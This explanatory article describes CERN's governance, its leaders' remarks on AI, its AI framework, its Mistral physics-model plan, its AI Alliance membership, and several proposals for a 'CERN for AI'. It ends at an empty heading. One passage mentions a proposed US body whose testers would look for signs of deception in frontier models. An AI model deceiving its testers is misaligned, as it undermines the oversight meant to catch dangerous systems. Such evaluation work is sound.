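# CERN's directors-general, the AI Alliance and proposals for a "CERN for AI"

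## What is CERN, and what does its director-general decide?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental laboratory for particle physics on the Swiss-French border near Geneva. Its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is a 27-kilometre underground ring in which physicists collide protons at very high energy and record the debris. CERN comes up in debates about artificial intelligence for two unrelated reasons. First, it uses AI itself, mostly to sift collision data, and in December 2023 IBM and Meta listed it as a founding member of the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI. Second, many researchers, think tanks and politicians have called for a "CERN for AI", a shared, publicly funded AI laboratory on what they take to be CERN's model. CERN's leaders are responsible for its own use of AI but have no control over what other people propose in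 its name.

Three terms recur in those proposals. A foundation model is an AI model that developers train once on a very large dataset and then adapt to many tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human abilities across nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Why twelve states built a laboratory together

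Lew Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* documents the first steps: a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949, a UNESCO resolution in Florence in 1950, and an agreement in Geneva in February 1952 that set up a provisional council to plan the laboratory. Twelve states signed a treaty in 1953. CERN's *Our Member States* page lists them as Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. The treaty came into force on 29 September 1954.

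*Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (Jean-Michel Favre, 2017), a set of slides from CERN's Legal Service, gives two motives for founding CERN: to restore Europe's scientific standing after the Second World War and to get European states to collaborate peacefully. Two other factors were that large accelerators cost more than most of these countries could easily pay alone, and that European physicists were leaving for the United States. People disagree about which of these factors made CERN succeed, and the answer matters a good deal to anyone who wants to copy it.

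CERN builds and runs the accelerators, but most of the scientists who use them work for other institutions. The appendices to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) list the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff on CERN's own budget at the end of 2025. They also list 1,235 fellows and graduates, and 12,639 "users", who mostly belong to universities and institutes elsewhere and come to CERN for their experiments. A report of "AI at CERN" may therefore describe the work of a university group that CERN does not employ. Such groups are drawn by the data. The experiments recorded 252 petabytes of raw data in 2025, and CERN now stores more than an exabyte (a thousand petabytes) from the LHC.

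### The terms of the treaty

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) sets up the organisation for nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and research "essentially related thereto". Article II bars CERN from any "concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available.

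The same article limits CERN to building and operating laboratories for high-energy particles and organising international co-operation in nuclear research. CERN can use AI as a tool for that work, but the article does not list AI research for its own sake. It would be hard to read the phrase "essentially related", even generously, as covering a laboratory for general-purpose AI. The member states could add activities by amending the Convention, but every one of them would have to accept the change in writing.

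The Convention also bars the Director-General and staff from taking instructions from any government, and the member states, which fund the laboratory, agree not to try to influence them. A state that disagrees with CERN's decisions can leave, with effect from the end of the financial year after it gives notice. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 but rejoined in 1983.

### Who pays and who votes

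CERN has 25 member states, the newest being Slovenia, which joined in June 2025. Membership has not been strictly European since Israel joined in 2014. CERN's *Our Stakeholders* page also lists 11 associate members, which pay less and have no vote.

Each member pays according to its net national income, averaged over the three latest years for which figures exist. CERN set the members' total contribution for 2026 at 1,232 million Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4% of it, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%, together nearly half. Estonia pays 0.17%, or about 2 million francs.

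In 2025 CERN had revenue of 1,438 million francs, including 1,228 million from its member states, and spent 1,398 million. After a 60-million payment into the pension fund, it ended the year with an accumulated budget deficit of 220 million. CERN spent 120 million on the LHC upgrade, 91 million on energy and water, and 16 million, a little over 1% of its spending, on research and development in computing. This last category covers new data-selection methods for the experiments and work on quantum technology.

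The CERN Council is in charge of all this. Each member state sends two delegates, and according to CERN's *Our Governance* page, one represents the government and the other the country's scientists. The two share a single vote, and Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. It typically meets four times a year, according to cernipedia's *CERN Council* entry.

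How much a state pays matters more in the Finance Committee, one level below the Council, where every member state also has a seat. To recommend the 2025 progress report, for example, the committee needed a majority of the states voting and the support of states paying at least 51% of all contributions. If the committee refuses to recommend a proposal that needs its backing, the proposal goes back for more work. After a second refusal, the Council may vote on it anyway.

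In the Council's current rules of procedure, CERN (2023) sets out the majorities for different kinds of decision. The main ones are these:

| Decision | Majority needed in the Council |
|---|---|
| Admitting a member state; amending the Convention | All member states |
| Starting a new programme of activities; fixing the scale of contributions; appointing or dismissing the Director-General; giving the Director-General extra authority; co-operation agreements with states and intergovernmental bodies | Two-thirds of all member states |
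| Adopting the budget | Two-thirds of the states present and voting |
| Matters for which the treaty sets no higher bar | Simple majority of the states present and voting |

CERN has 25 member states, so a two-thirds majority of all members requires 17 votes in favour. Abstentions and absences make that number harder to reach.

### What the Director-General can do alone

The Director-General is CERN's chief executive and legal representative. The Council usually appoints the Director-General for five years. The Director-General runs the laboratory within the programmes and budget that the Council has approved, carries out the Council's decisions, directs the staff and keeps the accounts. The Director-General also proposes the directors and department heads, whom the Council appoints.

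On larger matters, the Director-General proposes and the Council decides. The Director-General attends every Council meeting as its secretary but cannot vote. A determined Director-General can still do much to shape which questions the 25 member governments consider, and in what form. According to Favre, the Director-General prepares proposals for the Council in every domain, scientific, technical and administrative. The Council's President also consults the Director-General on the agenda, and a member state that wants a paper prepared must ask both of them in writing a month ahead.

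Outside management and finance, the Director-General can act for CERN only where the Council has delegated the authority, which also requires a vote of two-thirds of all members. This includes accepting gifts, which may not carry conditions that conflict with CERN's purposes.

It is less clear who must approve partnerships such as CERN's membership of the AI Alliance. Article VIII of the treaty allows CERN to co-operate with "other organizations and institutions" by a two-thirds decision of the Council. Read literally, that covers an industry group. But in the list of majorities in its rules of procedure, CERN applies the article only to co-operation with states and intergovernmental bodies. CERN also signed 89 knowledge-transfer agreements in 2025, and the Council's delegates probably did not vote on each one. Management appears to sign ordinary partnerships on its own. If so, CERN's presence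 on a list of members is weak evidence that its member governments endorsed the partnership.

The Director-General can bind CERN by signing a contract within the approved budget, but a statement that CERN should take on a new task is only a proposal until the Council votes. A Director-General's remarks on what governments should do about AI are the opinion of a well-placed physicist and have no legal force. Listeners also cannot treat them as a report of the Council's view, because under the rules only the Council's President may issue public information about the Council's discussions, after consulting the Director-General.

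### Gianotti and Thomson

Two people have held the post while AI has been a major political subject. Fabiola Gianotti, an Italian experimental physicist, became known for her work on ATLAS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC. She led the collaboration from 2009 to 2013 and in July 2012 presented its evidence for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. According to LHC Closer's *CERN in short*, the Council selected her in November 2014 for a five-year term starting in January 2016.

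CERN's *193 Council decisions* (2019) notes a new search committee for the following term and a special session on 6 November 2019 to choose one candidate. The Council chose Gianotti again, and she stayed until the end of 2025. No one else has led the laboratory alone for ten years, according to the list of directors-general on CERN's *Our People* page, which begins with Felix Bloch in 1954.

Gianotti spent much of her second term preparing for what comes after the LHC. In March 2025 CERN delivered a feasibility study for the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a ring about 91 kilometres around. It would first collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, to produce many Higgs bosons. Later the same tunnel could hold a proton collider far more powerful than the LHC.

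Mark Thomson, a British experimental physicist, became director-general on 1 January 2026. According to CERN's *Mark Thomson* page, he received his doctorate from Oxford in 1991 and moved to CERN in 1994, where he worked on OPAL, an experiment at the LHC's predecessor. There he made precise measurements of the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. He later became a professor at Cambridge and moved into neutrino physics, and from 2015 he was one of the first two leaders of the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment in the United States. In 2018 he became head of the Science and Technology Facilities Council, the British agency that funds particle physics.

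That last job also made him the UK's delegate to the CERN Council, which chose him as director-general in November 2024 and confirmed him in December, for a term that runs to the end of 2030. Physics World's *UK particle physicist Mark Thomson selected as next CERN boss* reports that a search committee put forward three candidates. The magazine understood the other two to be Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch science minister, and the Greek particle physicist Paris Sphicas.

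Thomson described three priorities to the physicist and writer Harry Cliff in *CERN's next Director-General*. The first is the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade that should raise the number of collisions about tenfold. The LHC has been shut down since mid-2026 while thousands of specialists carry out the work, and it should restart around 2030. The second priority is the collider that will follow the LHC, and the third is a 20-to-25-year plan for CERN's smaller accelerators. Thomson and Cliff discussed AI only as a way to get more out of the data. However, CERN's new management structure includes the new post of chief information officer, whose duties include AI across the organisation.

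The FCC is the hard part of the director-general's job. It would cost an estimated 15 billion francs, which Thomson stresses CERN would spread over roughly 15 years. That is still about a billion a year, a large sum for an organisation with a yearly revenue of 1.4 billion and a deficit to clear. Cliff writes that CERN can afford the project only if partners beyond the member states contribute. Germany, the largest contributor, publicly objected to the cost in 2024. Any expensive new project at CERN, including one in AI, would compete with the FCC for the same governments' money.

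The Director-General can argue for the FCC but cannot commit CERN to building it. That decision rests with the Council, which is expected to make it in 2028, according to E2's *CERN’s new Director-General visits Bern* (2026), an article in a Swiss publication on research policy. Thomson has argued for the FCC since before he took office, and in August 2026 he told an audience in Bern that it was "the right choice for CERN". In May 2026 the Council adopted a new European strategy for particle physics with the FCC as the clear priority, but this did not commit CERN to building it either.

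## What have CERN's leaders said about AI, and what has CERN joined?

Thomson and Gianotti have both described AI as a tool for physics. In early February 2025, eleven months before he became CERN's director-general, Thomson told the Guardian that machine learning would bring advances in particle physics comparable to the prediction of protein structures. Google DeepMind scientists had won a Nobel Prize for that work the previous October. The Irish Examiner's *AI to revolutionise fundamental physics and ‘could show how universe will end’*, a reprint of the Guardian article, quotes him as calling the gains "very, very, very big improvements". He reasoned that collision data, like protein folding, is a very complex problem, so a very complex technique works well on it.

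"We are going to use AI more and more," Gianotti says in Swissinfo's *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries* (2026). She had stepped down as director-general six months before the article was published in July, so she was making a prediction as a former director, not announcing policy.

Neither of the two directors-general who have led CERN during the debate appears to have commented publicly on a "CERN for AI", the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. Their silence may mean very little, since a Director-General who is asking governments for a 15-billion-franc collider has no obvious reason to volunteer an opinion on whether they should also pay for an AI laboratory. But neither advocates nor opponents of a "CERN for AI" can claim their support.

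### Choosing among 40 million collisions a second

The LHC produces about 40 million collisions a second. Maurizio Pierini, a CERN physicist, told Swissinfo that no computing infrastructure on the planet could handle all the data. The experiments therefore use a real-time filter, called a trigger, to decide which collisions to keep. Physicists cannot recover the collisions it rejects.

During the search for the Higgs boson, the filter picked out about 1,000 collisions a second, or one in 40,000. Peter Higgs had predicted the particle in the 1960s, so physicists could program the filter to select traces that matched the theory. But a filter like this may throw away evidence of something that nobody has predicted.

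Pierini wants to use AI to reduce that risk. The electronics in the filter are so limited that "you cannot put ChatGPT in it", he says, so he used small neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. These can fit on the existing chips and reach a decision in nanoseconds. Some of them do anomaly detection, which means they flag collisions that deviate from the patterns that existing theories predict. Physicists have tested the method at the LHC and plan to use it in the upgraded machine. A flagged collision is not yet a discovery, since a faulty detector can also produce odd data, but physicists will have the record to examine.

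Thomson's example was the search for pairs of Higgs bosons, which the LHC produces very rarely and which decay almost immediately into more familiar particles. By studying these pairs, physicists could measure for the first time how the Higgs particle gives mass to itself. The result could help them understand how particles acquired mass just after the big bang, and whether the Higgs field is in its final, stable state or could one day change again, which would destroy the universe as we know it. Thomson told the Guardian that five years earlier he would have assumed the measurement was beyond the LHC, but "Now I'm confident we are going to make a good measurement."

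That forecast can't be tested until the upgraded LHC starts up around 2030 and produces data. There is better evidence that AI already helps. Pierini credits early machine-learning algorithms with a part in the 2012 Higgs discovery. He says newer ones can sometimes make an analysis hundreds of times more precise and save millions of francs, though he gives no calculations to support this.

Pierini argues in Swissinfo that CERN needs a larger collider even if AI can get much more out of the LHC, because AI cannot substitute for data that only the new collider could produce. He and Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who works with CERN, expect AI to help design the new collider's detectors. It might also help find cheaper materials for the magnets.

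### A proposal for a European AI Research Council

CERN as an institution has said more about AI policy than its leaders have. In June 2025, while Gianotti was still director-general, it signed a joint response to a European Commission consultation on AI in science with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the European Southern Observatory and the Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron research centre in Grenoble. The response, *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), is the nearest thing to an official CERN position on a "CERN for AI".

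The four organisations proposed a high-level AI Research Council, which would set the direction for AI in European science and oversee how the strategy was carried out. A small number of Centres of Excellence would operate under it, some of them inside existing research organisations. The centres would run a shared research programme, offer services and training, and work with networks such as CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. Before building anything, they would also consider whether AI was the best approach to the scientific question. The four organisations presented the plan as an addition to RAISE, the Commission's programme to pool resources for AI in science.

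They also asked for a share of Europe's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres built with public and private money. Scientists would need either funding to use them or a reserved allocation, and the organisations offered to help divide the computing time fairly between disciplines.

The signatories use "CERN for AI" in two ways. They first call it "a possible model" for a shared European vision. Later they apply the name to the existing European research organisations, which they say already bring scientists and governments together to advance AI research. On the second reading, Europe would mainly need to connect and fund the laboratories it has, rather than found a new one. That would suit the signatories, which might host some of the centres.

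The proposal has little in common with the more ambitious plans for a "CERN for AI". It covers AI for science and does not mention building frontier AI or AGI. The four organisations gave no budget and did not say who would sit on the new council or how it would vote. CERN did not offer to take on general AI research itself, which would fit poorly with its Convention. The response shows that CERN's management was willing to lend its name and experience to a European network, but it does not commit the member states to anything.

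### CERN's rules for its own AI

CERN used AI for decades before it had a CERN-wide policy on it. In 1987 its engineers built a system to find faults in the Proton Synchrotron, one of its older accelerators. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing until the end of 2025, remembers that senior colleagues were sceptical when a group of students proposed neural networks for the L3 experiment almost thirty years ago. "Could CERN live without AI? The answer is no," he wrote in *Why we need a CERN-wide AI strategy* in November 2025.

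By then each part of CERN had its own AI projects, and management worried that they were duplicating work. CERN set up a steering committee in April 2025 to write a common strategy, and the senior management approved a first version that November. Thomson's management expanded it in 2026 into the *Strategic Framework for Artificial Intelligence at CERN*, which runs to 2030. In it CERN sets five objectives:

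1. Strengthen scientific discovery through better analysis, simulation and design.
2. Make accelerators, detectors and administration more reliable and efficient, with less energy and manual work.
3. Build shared AI tools, infrastructure and governance for the whole organisation.
4. Train, attract and keep people with AI skills.
5. Become a credible partner in European AI for science, with access to shared computers, funding and expertise.

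The framework divides AI technology into five layers: energy, computing hardware, infrastructure, models and applications. CERN will concentrate on the last three and get energy and hardware through suppliers and partners, including EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme. Even in those three layers, CERN plans to adopt mature products and develop its own only where its work has unusual requirements, as the trigger does. This division of labour is sensible for a physics laboratory, but it also means that CERN has no plan to acquire the enormous computing capacity that a frontier AI laboratory would need.

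CERN gives the upgraded LHC first priority for AI resources, followed by work on future colliders. It may turn down other AI projects even when others offer to pay for them. It also expects AI to replace or simplify existing methods, so that the new tools do not just add to everyone's workload.

CERN requires strict validation, human oversight and clear procedures for handling failures in systems where a failure could endanger people or stop essential operations. It calls these requirements "non-negotiable". Elsewhere it encourages experimentation and accepts failure, as long as staff contain the damage and learn from it. Departments and experiments keep control of their own scientific and technical choices, while the chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, coordinates the overall effort.

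In a separate set of general principles, CERN requires that all AI remain under human control and that a human assess and validate its outputs. It also bans any military use of AI at CERN, in line with the Convention. The rule on human control is hard to apply literally to a filter that decides in nanoseconds which collisions to keep, since no physicist can review each one it rejects. In practice, people can test the algorithm beforehand and check samples of what it keeps and discards.

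These rules govern how CERN's staff and users handle AI. They are not a position on the risks of frontier AI. CERN's concerns are mostly those of any careful large employer: privacy, cybersecurity, bias, reliability and reputation.

CERN also asserts its independence from the European Union, whose policies and regulations do not bind it. CERN recognises the importance of the EU's AI priorities in the framework and promises to work closely with the Commission, but on terms that preserve its "autonomy over its mission, governance, and technical choices". The Commission can therefore invite CERN to join a programme such as RAISE but cannot assign it a role.

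It is unclear how much CERN will spend on this. The framework contains no budget, because CERN left the money and the timetable to a separate implementation plan. In June 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence* web page of CERN's chief information officer still marked that plan and a new AI programme committee as "coming soon".

### A physics model with Mistral

Four months later, on 15 October 2026, CERN and the French AI company Mistral announced that they had signed a statement of intent to develop foundation models for science. They want to start with a "Large Physics Model", which CERN calls the first foundation model for collider physics.

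The model would take over much of what physicists call reconstruction. A detector's many sensors record electrical signals, and physicists must work out from these which particles came out of the collision, in which directions and with how much energy. At present they use a chain of specialised algorithms, each working on the output of the one before. Many of these algorithms already use machine learning. Mistral and CERN hope that a single model can learn the whole chain and also identify particles, flag unexpected signals and evaluate designs for future detectors.

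The physicists plan to train the model on billions of simulated proton collisions. Because they know exactly which particles they put into each simulation, they can correct the model when it is wrong. But the model can also learn the simulation's errors, so the physicists will have to check it carefully against real collisions.

*CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, from Nikhef, the Dutch national institute for particle physics, describes such a model as similar to ChatGPT but trained on measurements, analyses, publications and theory so that it can help answer questions about physics. CERN's announcement mentions only simulated collisions as training data, and this narrower description is the safer guide to what CERN and Mistral have agreed to attempt.

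CERN and Mistral have publicly agreed on little so far. *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026), published the day after the announcement, cited Reuters in noting that neither partner gave a budget or a timeline. Porcari said the partners wanted AI capabilities that "can serve the whole physics community and be shared". Mistral often lets others download its models, but the announcement contains no promise to release this one. It quoted no CERN official other than Porcari, so it included no comment from Thomson.

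CERN and Mistral announced the agreement at an AI summit in Dublin, according to Nikhef. Sascha Caron, a Nikhef physicist, said there that Europe must invest quickly and heavily in its own AI infrastructure to stay at the forefront of science. Caron was speaking as a researcher, not for CERN. Under the agreement, CERN contributes its physics, data and computing expertise, and Mistral contributes its experience of training large models. The partnership is between one laboratory and one company and does not create a shared public laboratory, though both sides hope the methods will later be useful in other sciences.

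### CERN in the AI Alliance

CERN's link with the AI Alliance is older and much looser. When IBM and Meta launched the group in December 2023, they named CERN in the headline, among more than 50 "Founding Members and Collaborators". The AI Alliance's full list used the phrase "partners and collaborators". Neither phrase makes clear whether CERN was formally a founding member. The list also included universities, chip companies, NASA and the US National Science Foundation.

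IBM and Meta gave the group six objectives:

- develop benchmarks, standards and safety tools for AI;
- advance open foundation models, including models for science;
- encourage the software that AI chips need;
- support AI skills and exploratory research;
- produce educational material for the public and policymakers;
- promote open development through new projects and events.

Dozens of members supplied quotations for the launch, and several, including Imperial College London, described themselves as founding members. The director of the Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste explained what his scientists hoped to gain. Nobody from CERN was quoted, and CERN does not seem to have published a statement about joining.

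CERN's later involvement is just as hard to find. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025), which by then had more than 180 member organisations, split into two American non-profits: a research and education laboratory, organised as a charity, and a trade association that promotes open-source AI to governments and industry. It named people from organisations such as IBM, Meta and ETH Zurich to the two boards, but no one from CERN. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page also lists no one from CERN among the current board members and staff. CERN could have held one of the 20 seats on the steering committee that oversees the group's projects, because the Alliance did not name the organisations that held them. There is no sign that it did, and it is unclear whether CERN is still a member.

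The split matters when judging whether CERN's membership implies a political position. Members of the trade association automatically belong to the wider Alliance, but an organisation can belong to the Alliance without joining the association. The association campaigns against rules that it thinks would hold back open-source AI, and the AI Alliance's website warns of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models". Companies pay to join the association, and their fees fund publicity, policy papers and briefings for the US Congress. The highest-paying members get a seat on its policy committee. The website names ten association members, all of them companies.

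CERN had good reasons of its own to join a group that promotes open science. Its Convention requires it to publish its results, and its AI framework favours open-source software and open data. The AI Alliance was never purely technical, since its 2023 objectives included informing policymakers about "precision regulation". But CERN describes itself in the framework as "a neutral scientific organisation", and its membership does not imply that it agrees with IBM or Meta about how governments should regulate AI, or that it has a view on American AI law.

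In April 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) started Project Tapestry, which is closer to what advocates of a "CERN for AI" have in mind. It is a plan for many institutions and countries to train open frontier models together. Participants would contribute computing power, expertise and data to a shared base model without giving up control of their data. Each could then adapt the model to its own language, laws or industry. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher who used to work at Meta, joined as chief science adviser. He argued that a handful of private companies should not control AI through proprietary products.

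The Alliance completed Tapestry's first milestone on 1 September and then announced wider work with Vietnam and India, according to the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page. It wants to raise more than $100 million for open data, models and agents across its two organisations. Tapestry lacks the treaty and compulsory government contributions that have kept CERN going since 1954.

CERN has relevant experience. Its CAFEIN platform trains AI on confidential data held in different places without moving the data. CERN first developed it to detect faults in accelerators, and researchers now use it to help diagnose and predict brain disease in stroke patients. But the Alliance did not mention CERN when it launched Tapestry, and CERN has not announced that it is taking part in the project.

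## Who has proposed a "CERN for AI", and what came of it?

Since 2017, people have used the name "CERN for AI" for a public research laboratory, a network of existing institutes, a European rival to OpenAI, an international project to build AGI, and a group of data centres. None of these appears to have a treaty, as CERN had from 1953, or a group of states ready to sign one. The European Union has gone furthest, with two programmes it has likened to CERN, but it has committed far less money to them than the most ambitious advocates wanted.

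### The first calls

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made one of the earliest calls for a "CERN for AI" in July 2017, in a New York Times article headed *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck*. Marcus thought that university groups were too small to solve the hardest problems in AI, and that companies preferred narrow problems with a quick commercial return. He envied CERN and suggested an international mission to teach machines to understand what they read, with results that would belong to the public. Private companies have since built machines that read very well, so later advocates have the opposite worry, that AI is advancing quickly under the control of a few firms.

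In January 2018 the German computer scientist Philipp Slusallek asked in an article on the OECD Forum, a discussion platform, whether the world needed a "CERN for AI". Later that year he helped found CLAIRE, the confederation now called CAIRNE. According to CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* page, the idea has been a signature element of its plans ever since. CLAIRE wanted publicly owned and operated computing infrastructure, together with advanced research and "pre-competitive" development, meaning work that all companies can use before they compete with products.

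CLAIRE's reading list on the subject suggests how widely the phrase spread. It includes a 2018 white paper on AGI from the Foresight Institute in California, India's national AI strategy of the same year, a 2023 report from the Tony Blair Institute in London, and a June 2023 letter to the Financial Times headed "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric".

### A network for scientists

In March 2024 the Scientific Advice Mechanism, which gives the European Commission independent scientific advice, proposed what Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS calls a "CERN for AI in Science". *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Hogan, 2025) describes the proposal as a "distributed institute for AI". The institute would help scientists in all fields use AI, and would work across many locations rather than at a single site like CERN.

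Press reports have put the cost of the advisers' plan at €100 billion. Neither Renda nor Hogan gives a cost, and the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. It would be surprisingly high for a network that supports scientists, at about three times the cost of the most detailed plan for a European frontier AI laboratory.

Renda tried to combine the advisers' institute with CLAIRE's much broader "AI moonshot", which several other associations had by then endorsed, and with a proposed fund for Europe's public digital infrastructure. He hoped one large initiative would appeal more to EU leaders, who were worried about competitiveness and dependence on foreign technology.

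### A European developer of frontier models

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argued that frontier models had become too expensive for any single European government or company. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, mostly from an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million by the end of that year.

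CFG, a think tank, estimated that competing would cost €30–35 billion over three years, as the press accurately reported. That is more than €10 billion a year, roughly seven times CERN's annual revenue, and no government has promised the money. Most of the project's researchers would work at a single "talent hub", and the computers would be at one to five other sites. CFG did not choose a city for any of them.

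The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) followed this in early 2025 with *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for how the institution would work. The institution's mission would be to make general-purpose AI that people can trust. Its researchers would study how to interpret AI models and make them reliable, scale up the most promising methods into advanced systems, apply those systems to social problems, and improve the underlying hardware.

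CFG's proposed institution would work on two tracks. On the first, programme directors would pick ambitious goals and pay outside universities and companies to pursue them. CFG took this method from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA works quite differently from CERN and avoids hiring permanent researchers so that it can move money and people quickly. On the second track, the institution would employ its own teams, who would work closely together on research that needs secrecy or a fast exchange of ideas.

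Much of the security also depends on the two tracks. Programmes with different security requirements would run side by side, and the most sensitive work would stay in-house. CFG wants to protect new algorithms from industrial espionage and prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Protection would become stricter as the systems became more capable. The 2024 plan also called for rigorous screening of private companies before they could contribute money, and for openness only where it was responsible.

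The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later in lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology. A board of member countries would have ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing AI systems.

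CFG recommends a joint undertaking, a type of public-private body that the EU can create under Article 187 of its existing treaty and already uses for its supercomputers. This would be quicker than negotiating and ratifying a new treaty like CERN's convention. The EU, member countries and companies would fund it, with some income from licensing technology and renting out computers.

In 2024 CFG wrote of giving Europe the computing power to build its own frontier models. The 2025 version is more cautious about timing. The institution should be able to advance the world's most capable systems "one day", but need not start there. It should still improve Europe's economy and security from its first day, which would be difficult while it was hiring staff.

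### The Italian proposal

Giorgio Parisi, an Italian physicist and Nobel laureate, and Pierluigi Contucci, a professor at the University of Bologna, have gathered a more academic group to support a proposed European Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. According to Unibo Magazine, contributors to their manifesto include the mathematician Cédric Villani, the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf and Yann LeCun, who now also advises Project Tapestry. A Catholic bishop also took part in the discussions.

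The first principle of the University of Bologna's manifesto, *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull’Intelligenza Artificiale*, is to prioritise fundamental research. The centre would study the mechanisms and limits of AI, develop open models and try to reduce AI's energy use. It would also work with start-ups and try to protect them from being bought too early. Parisi wants its scientists to study the human brain for ideas about how to improve on today's models.

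The group asks for "ever-growing computing power" but has not published a budget, a site or a list of member states. It also has not said whether the centre would try to match the largest commercial models. That choice would greatly affect the cost, because a laboratory devoted to theory could do useful work with far fewer chips than CFG has in mind.

Parisi and his colleagues presented this plan on 26 February 2026 at the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences. The academy reported that Anna Maria Bernini, Italy's minister for universities and research, gave it her "full support". She said she would work within the EU's Council and Commission for an autonomous and coordinated AI research programme. She did not announce any money, and her support was not an offer to host or pay for the project.

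The programme for that day, the Accademia dei Lincei's *«Incontri Interdisciplinari» Presentazione Centro Europeo per intelligenza artificiale* (2026), lists the physicist Luciano Maiani, CERN's director-general from 1999 to 2003, as a speaker. He was not speaking for the laboratory.

Seven months later the centre was still only a proposal. In September 2026 it was one of several ideas for the future of European AI research discussed in Gubbio, Umbria, according to Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business newspaper, had already noted that earlier attempts at an "AI CERN" never acquired CERN's institutional and political weight.

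### A joint laboratory for AI safety

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues described four international bodies that might help to manage advanced AI. One of them, the AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers together to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues compared it to CERN and to ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France.

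The project would have a large supply of computing power, but it would get its most advanced models through agreements with the companies that develop them. This would save the cost of training such models and avoid adding another competitor to the race. However, the project would depend on companies that may have commercial or security reasons to refuse access. Safety researchers who left the companies to join the project might also have done more good by staying, because there they work directly on the models that people will use.

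Ho and colleagues did not think the project had to be an intergovernmental organisation like CERN. Companies and civil society groups have much of the expertise and could take part directly. The paper did not include a site, a budget or a list of founding countries.

### Hassabis and the last steps to AGI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a "CERN for AI" with a much larger task. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in developing bigger models if every other major company agreed to one, and he replied, "I think so." New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

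Hassabis then said that he sometimes talked about an "international CERN equivalent for AI". He said he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate as AGI drew near. The best minds in the world would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, social scientists and economists helping to decide what people want from the technology.

He did not say which countries would join, where the laboratory would be, who would pay for it, or what would happen to the companies now competing to be first, including his own. He said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright remarked that a promise to pause if everyone else does is easy to make, because nobody expects that to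 happen soon.

Six months later, Hassabis made a proposal that one government could carry out. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026, he called for an American standards body for frontier AI. Its model is FINRA, the body funded by the US securities industry that regulates stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

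The body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models. Companies would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. If the tests proved effective, passing them could become a condition for selling a frontier model in the United States. The rules could apply to foreign and open models too, but not to less capable models from universities or start-ups. If the situation were serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

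Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, and that his talks with the US administration had been "very positive". The essay does not mention CERN. The body would examine private companies' models and would not build any itself. He presented it as a first step towards international standards, so he may still want a shared laboratory later, but he has put his effort into the plan that does not need worldwide agreement.

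The main proposals differ on almost every practical point:

| Proposal | Members | Site | Cost | Would it build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission advisers' institute, 2024 | European research organisations | Many locations | No confirmed figure | Not its purpose |
| CFG's institution, 2024–25 | EU and EEA states, plus partners such as the UK | One research hub and one to five computing sites, none chosen | €30–35 billion over three years | Yes, eventually |
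| Parisi and Contucci's centre | European, with no states named | Not chosen | Not given | Not stated |
| Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, 2023 | Open to governments, companies and civil society | Not given | Not given | No, it would study other developers' models |
| Hassabis's international laboratory, 2026 | Ideally the whole world | Not given | Not given | Yes, up to AGI |

### What the European Commission did

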